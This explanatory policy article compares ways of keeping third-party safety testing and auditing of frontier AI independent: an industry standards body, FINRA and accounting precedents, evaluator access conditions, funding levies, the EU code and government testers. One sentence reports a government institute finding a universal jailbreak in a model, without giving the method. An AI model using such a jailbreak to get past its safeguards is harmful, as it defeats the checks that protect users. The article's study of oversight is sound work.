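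OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other details of the plan come from unnamed sources. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, the companies do not appear to have announced a launch or a chief executive.

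*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how developers should keep their existing voluntary promises. It would also set the qualifications for independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members thought the US government's testing centre had too few resources and wanted to supplement its work with more tests.

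The group has reportedly discussed several people for the senior posts, including Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration. Krishnan was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI.

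The reported candidates for science adviser are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Few people know more about testing AI for dangerous behaviour. But Barnes would advise on the qualifications that METR and its competitors need, and Christiano would advise on standards for OpenAI, whose parent foundation he helps govern. Both could advise on the science and take no part in accreditation decisions.

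### Opposition from Meta, Nvidia and Cohere

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). 李 attributes the draft order's failure to opposition from Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Huang has said publicly that the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science".

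Nvidia would sell fewer chips if a standards body slowed the industry down. Meta's worry is that a body founded by three of its competitors would decide when Meta had to follow its rules. The Authority reportedly does not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in its first round, but its standards could apply to them later if their models reached a capability threshold, which the Authority would set.

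Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Cohere competes with all three companies, so it has a conflict of interest too, but the objection is reasonable. A rule that every developer must employ 50 security specialists, for example, would cost Google almost nothing and could put a start-up out of business. The three founding companies could support such a rule in good faith, because they already employ such specialists and consider them necessary.

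### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

FINRA is a private nonprofit that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Almost any firm that sells shares to the American public must join. Members pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, so a member can't pay less because it disliked an inspection. FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, though its policy is to ignore them when it sets staff pay.

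FINRA's staff can demand a firm's records, fine it, suspend it or expel it, and can ban individual brokers from the industry. The federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its punishments. In 2024 a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC could review the decision.

Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Suppose a board has eight public members and seven from industry. If two of the public members hope to work for a developer, the industry could in practice have a majority of nine to six.

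FINRA's record is mixed. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, its largest penalty at the time, partly for giving customers false and misleading information. But a committee of its board found in 2009 that FINRA's predecessor had received warnings from at least five sources about the financier Allen Stanford, whose fraud cost investors billions of dollars. Its examiners also visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage regularly without finding his larger fraud. Madoff ran it through a part of the business that FINRA had no authority to inspect, and the SEC, which had that authority, also missed it.

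The AI companies have reportedly copied FINRA's industry funding but not its federal oversight. Stan notes that nobody has said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, because the law requires membership. A developer could leave the Authority, as AMD left the consortium behind SYSmark. The Authority could still have some influence if hospitals and banks refused to buy models from developers outside it.

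The developers' planned body also differs from FINRA in having so few founders. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of the budget, each would supply more than twice the 15 per cent share that serves as a warning sign in auditing. Rivals that agree to delay their products may also be breaking competition law. Cooperation among brokers is much easier to defend because Congress authorised FINRA and gave it a public supervisor.

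The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI advisers at two federal agencies, proposes that only neutral, non-industry money pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean. Developers' money would go towards shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons. But the tools also affect test results. If the shared software runs only single prompts, as AILuminate does, testers will find it hard to check for harms that develop over a long conversation, even if the written standard requires it.

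### Minimum conditions for an outside test

METR, Transluce, AVERI and five other organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. That month it published AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. Most outside testers negotiate confidential terms with each developer separately, so a common list would make it easier for them to refuse a bad contract.

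Adan and colleagues summarise the main conditions. Testers need to be able to ask the model whatever they like and, ideally, to examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power and time to explore and repeat tests thoroughly. They must also be free to decide the scope and methods and how to present the results. Brundage and colleagues report that AEF-1 also requires testers to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and rules out payment that depends on the result.

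Testers wrote this standard, and they would gain from better access and more computing power. But its conditions would help their competitors just as much, and would also help readers.

The joint test of AI agents by government institutes in July 2025 shows how the conditions work in practice. Eight countries and the European Commission took part. Singapore and Britain led the testing and analysis, while Kenya contributed tasks. The test took place before AEF-1 existed, so the table is a way of understanding the standard and not a judgement on whether anyone broke it:

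| AEF-1 condition | Singapore and Britain | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended access to the models | Met, since the lead institutes ran the models | Too little information: no recorded runs, but it may have been able to run them |
| Enough computing power and time | Probably met for computing power; too little information on time | Not met for Kenya's tasks, which relied on Singapore's platform |
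| Freedom over scope, methods and presentation | Largely met | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks, but Singapore supplied the scoring guides |
| Open methods | Largely met, including figures on how often judge models disagreed with people | Largely met, with Kenyan staff credited as co-authors |

How independent the same evaluation seems depends on whose independence is in question. Governments ran the test, so a buyer who wants to know whether an AI developer controlled it can be fairly reassured. A Kenyan official would learn much less about whether Kenya could repeat the test, which Adan and colleagues say the division of work doesn't settle.

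METR's November assessment of Anthropic had almost the opposite strengths, with deep access but heavy redactions. A simple pass mark for AEF-1 would not show that a tester was strong on access but weak on openness.

AEF-1 is also voluntary, so a developer that dislikes its conditions can look for a tester that doesn't require them, unless buyers or regulators would reject that tester's results.

### Rules for choosing and watching auditors

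*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes stricter rules for auditors, who would examine a whole company as well as its models. Anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait first. The wait before joining a developer matters because an auditor who hopes to work at OpenAI soon has a reason to be lenient with it.

Auditors would have to keep audits separate from consulting and list their financial ties in a public register. The lead auditor would sign the findings by name. Research on financial audits suggests that signatures improve the work, and they would also make it harder to hire a respectable figurehead while a conflicted subcontractor does the whole audit. Share ownership is harder to regulate, because anyone with an ordinary index fund probably owns a little of Google. The proposed ban covers lead auditors' direct holdings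 and leaves the rules on indirect holdings for later.

Contracts would follow standard terms, so a developer couldn't shop around for the auditor with the weakest terms. If a developer refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors sometimes do. The auditor would define its own measures instead of simply confirming the developer's, and would run its tests in an environment the developer can't observe. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried such a system on secure Nvidia hardware, though only with small models not in commercial use.

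The public might see only a summary or redacted version of an audit, while the company's board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text. This is a reasonable way to keep dangerous details private. But if the regulator has no experts of its own, there may be nobody outside the company who can tell whether the summary is fair.

Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would benefit if audits became compulsory, but some of the paper's proposals would cost them money, particularly the ban on selling consulting to the companies they audit.

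### Who could pay instead

Under the simplest version of the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers would still choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness and want progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026. They don't recommend a particular one, because there is little evidence about the alternatives beyond a few studies, such as the pollution experiment in Gujarat.

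Tech Policy Press proposes a shared AI Assessment Fund that leading developers would pay into. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. A tester that criticised OpenAI would then depend on OpenAI for only part of its income. But the Forum's members are developers, and if they also controlled the fund's grants, testers would have good reason to avoid research that embarrassed the developers as a group.

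A compulsory levy would be more reliable, because a developer couldn't stop paying after a bad report. The rate could be low. A levy of 0.1 per cent on the revenue of a developer at the $500 million threshold in Illinois's audit law would raise $500,000, about what Brundage and colleagues expect their lightest audit to cost. Larger developers would pay more, and the surplus could fund deeper tests. An independent board would still have to choose the testers, because most of the conflict of interest would remain if developers could direct the levy to auditors of their choice.

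Insurers could pay too. An insurer that covers the damage when a hospital's chatbot fails wants to know how likely a failure is, and loses money if the tester is too lenient. But it has no such interest in harms it doesn't cover, and insurers have been asking regulators to let them exclude some AI risks. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which would benefit if insurers took on this role.

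Business customers such as hospitals and banks could also provide money, because they want accurate results. If 200 hospitals each paid $2,500 a year, they would raise $500,000. But they would probably spend it on testing for risks to hospitals, so somebody else would have to pay for tests of biological weapons risks.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU already has rules on outside evaluators in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but developers that follow it can more easily show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to run their own tests and to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate each model before release.

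A developer can skip the outside evaluation in two main cases. One is when the new model is similar enough to a model the developer has already shown to be safe. The other is when the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any, for instance after a public call that stayed open for 20 working days. This second exception is sensible when qualified evaluators are scarce, but a developer that would rather not have outsiders could set unattractive terms and then report that nobody suitable had applied. The EU could reduce that risk by asking for the names of all applicants and the reasons for rejecting them.

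After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators behave responsibly. That protection matters to testers such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on developers for access.

The developer still picks the evaluators for the pre-release test and will usually have to pay them. The code also leaves much of what counts as appropriate access open to interpretation, so evaluators may have to argue about it with each developer. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed the code when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026.

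### A standards board like those in accounting

In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers a private board that writes standards but does no testing. Gadinis notes that California registered its inspectors in September but that they have no agreed standard to inspect against.

The precedent is international accounting, where professional bodies set up a committee to write standards in 1973 and largely ran it themselves for about 25 years. Then the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-writing board became separate from the industry that funded it. Its members worked full-time, gave up their posts at accounting firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments, but it can't rewrite the standards. More than 140 jurisdictions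 now require them.

This would give AI standards some protection from developers and politicians, but it might take a long time, because the accounting committee changed only when a regulator had something to withhold. Governments or large buyers would need similar leverage over the companies' Standards Authority. They could, for example, refuse to recognise its certificates until most of its board had no ties to developers.

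Independent standards don't make auditors independent. The United States had an independent accounting standards board long before Enron collapsed, and Arthur Andersen still approved Enron's accounts. Making auditors independent would also require changing who chooses and pays them.

A stock exchange could require audits as a condition of listing. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange, has asked the SEC to consider standards under which companies would have their AI risk policies and safeguards independently examined every year and report on them publicly, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026). The SEC supervises exchanges, so this plan has a federal overseer, which the Standards Authority lacks. But a developer that disliked the rules could list its shares elsewhere, and an exchange that earns listing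 fees has a reason not to drive companies away.

### Government testers and the White House

Government testers don't need developers' fees, and their findings can carry legal weight. Gadinis reports that Britain's AI Security Institute received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (one that works on many kinds of request) and published the result.

The American equivalent, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is in a weaker position. It is part of the Commerce Department and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. METR raised seven times CAISSI's annual funding in six months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that a new director lost the job within days in April and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing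 its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier described a similar arrangement, a reported plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the White House's science and cyber directors. A White House official had said it was meant to fix coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

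Critics fear the White House could soften findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result. The decision to stop publishing also came before the reported move, although the two White House directors had reportedly been invited to help manage the centre months earlier. Without the reports, outsiders can't check whether political pressure has affected the work.

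The White House has several interests in the results of safety tests. It wants the United States to lead in AI, and a damaging finding about an American model could hurt that effort, while it might welcome one about a Chinese model. It could also use a test to punish a company it disliked. A government tester can therefore be biased for or against a developer, and the bias may change after an election.

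Moving the centre to another department would not solve this. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the president since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. That includes the SEC, so a FINRA for AI with a federal supervisor would have some of the same problem. A regulator with fixed duties would still be harder to influence quietly. For example, Congress could require CAISSI to publish each evaluation within 30 days of a model's release or explain in writing what it had withheld for security reasons.

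Having more than one government test models would also help. If CAISSI cleared a model in which Britain's institute had found a serious fault, the disagreement would be hard to hide. Britain also wants AI companies to invest there, but it has less reason than the White House to protect American developers.

### The options side by side

The Standards Authority's row rests on news reports, and several other rows describe proposals whose details could change:

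| Option | Who pays | Who picks the tester | Who writes the test | Who can publish | Where the experts come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards Authority | Probably its members | Not announced; it would set auditors' qualifications | Not announced; it would set the standards | Not announced | Candidates include former officials, an investor and METR's founder |
| FINRA-style body with federal supervision | Mostly industry | The body, using its own staff | The body, under its supervisor | Probably the body, within security limits | Developers and research groups, at industry pay |
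| AEF-1 | Anyone, if pay does not depend on results | Usually the developer | The tester | The tester, who controls the presentation | Existing evaluators |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Developers, until a better model exists | Developers, on standard terms | The auditor, using agreed criteria | The auditor, sometimes with redactions | Evaluators, accountants, security firms and some former developer staff |
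| Pooled fund | Developers together | Ideally an independent board | The tester | The tester, if the grant terms allow | Existing evaluators and newcomers the money attracts |
| EU code | Usually the developer | The developer | The evaluator, within the access agreed | The evaluator, with some protection after release | Any qualified outsiders the developer can find |
| Accounting-style board | A separate foundation for the standards; probably developers for audits | Probably the developer | The board writes the standard and auditors choose the checks | Depends on the standard | Full-time experts who give up their company ties |
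| Government centre | Taxpayers | The government | Government staff | The government | Specialists willing to accept public pay |

The stock exchange's plan would probably resemble *Frontier AI Auditing*, with the listed company hiring an examiner from the same firms.

Some of these options would work better together. A levy could pay for the tests, an independent board could assign the testers, and AEF-1 could set the terms of their work. A government could then repeat a sample of the tests with its own staff. Developers would have much less control over any single result, though they would still know more about their models than anyone else.

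### Would strict rules leave enough testers?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety tests of frontier AI. In financial auditing, the US oversight body alone had more than 800 staff in 2024. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* says independent assessors already exist but calls the field "dramatically under-resourced". Fathom campaigns for independent assessment of AI, so it has an interest in more funding, but the estimate from Brundage and colleagues supports its claim.

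A rule that barred everyone who had worked for a developer could make the shortage of qualified testers much worse. Suppose there are 300 qualified testers, and 120 of them used to work for one of four developers, 30 at each. A general ban would leave 180 testers. If the rule barred people only from testing their former employer, each developer would still have 270 testers available.

Sending testers to a competitor works less well when the conflict comes from owning shares, because a tester who owns part of OpenAI might gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. It would be better to require lead testers to sell their shares in any frontier developer, and to give them time to do so when the company is private. People who can't sell could still do narrow technical jobs under supervision. Brundage and colleagues accept such exceptions if the auditor explains them prominently.

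Strict rules could also favour large developers. An audit that costs $300,000 to $600,000 would take at most 0.12 per cent of annual revenue from a company with revenue of $500 million, but 6 to 12 per cent from a start-up with $5 million. The start-up might decide not to release its model. A revenue threshold like the one in Illinois avoids most of this problem, but a small company can occasionally build a dangerous model. A regulator could keep the threshold for full audits and pay for a short, targeted test when a smaller developer's model shows signs of a dangerous ability.

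Large testing firms could benefit as well. A big accounting firm can afford lawyers, secure offices and a compliance department, while a group of six biologists probably can't. But the biologists may be better at judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Rules that let them work as subcontractors would keep their knowledge available, but they should also have the right to publish any findings the lead firm leaves out.

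The EU tightened its rules for medical devices before it had enough people to apply them. Brundage and colleagues think that existing groups and related professions could probably provide lighter audits for all frontier AI developers, but not the most demanding ones. Governments could therefore require the lighter audits now and announce when stricter rules will apply. The advance notice would give universities and testing firms a reason to train people, and give testers who own shares time to sell them.
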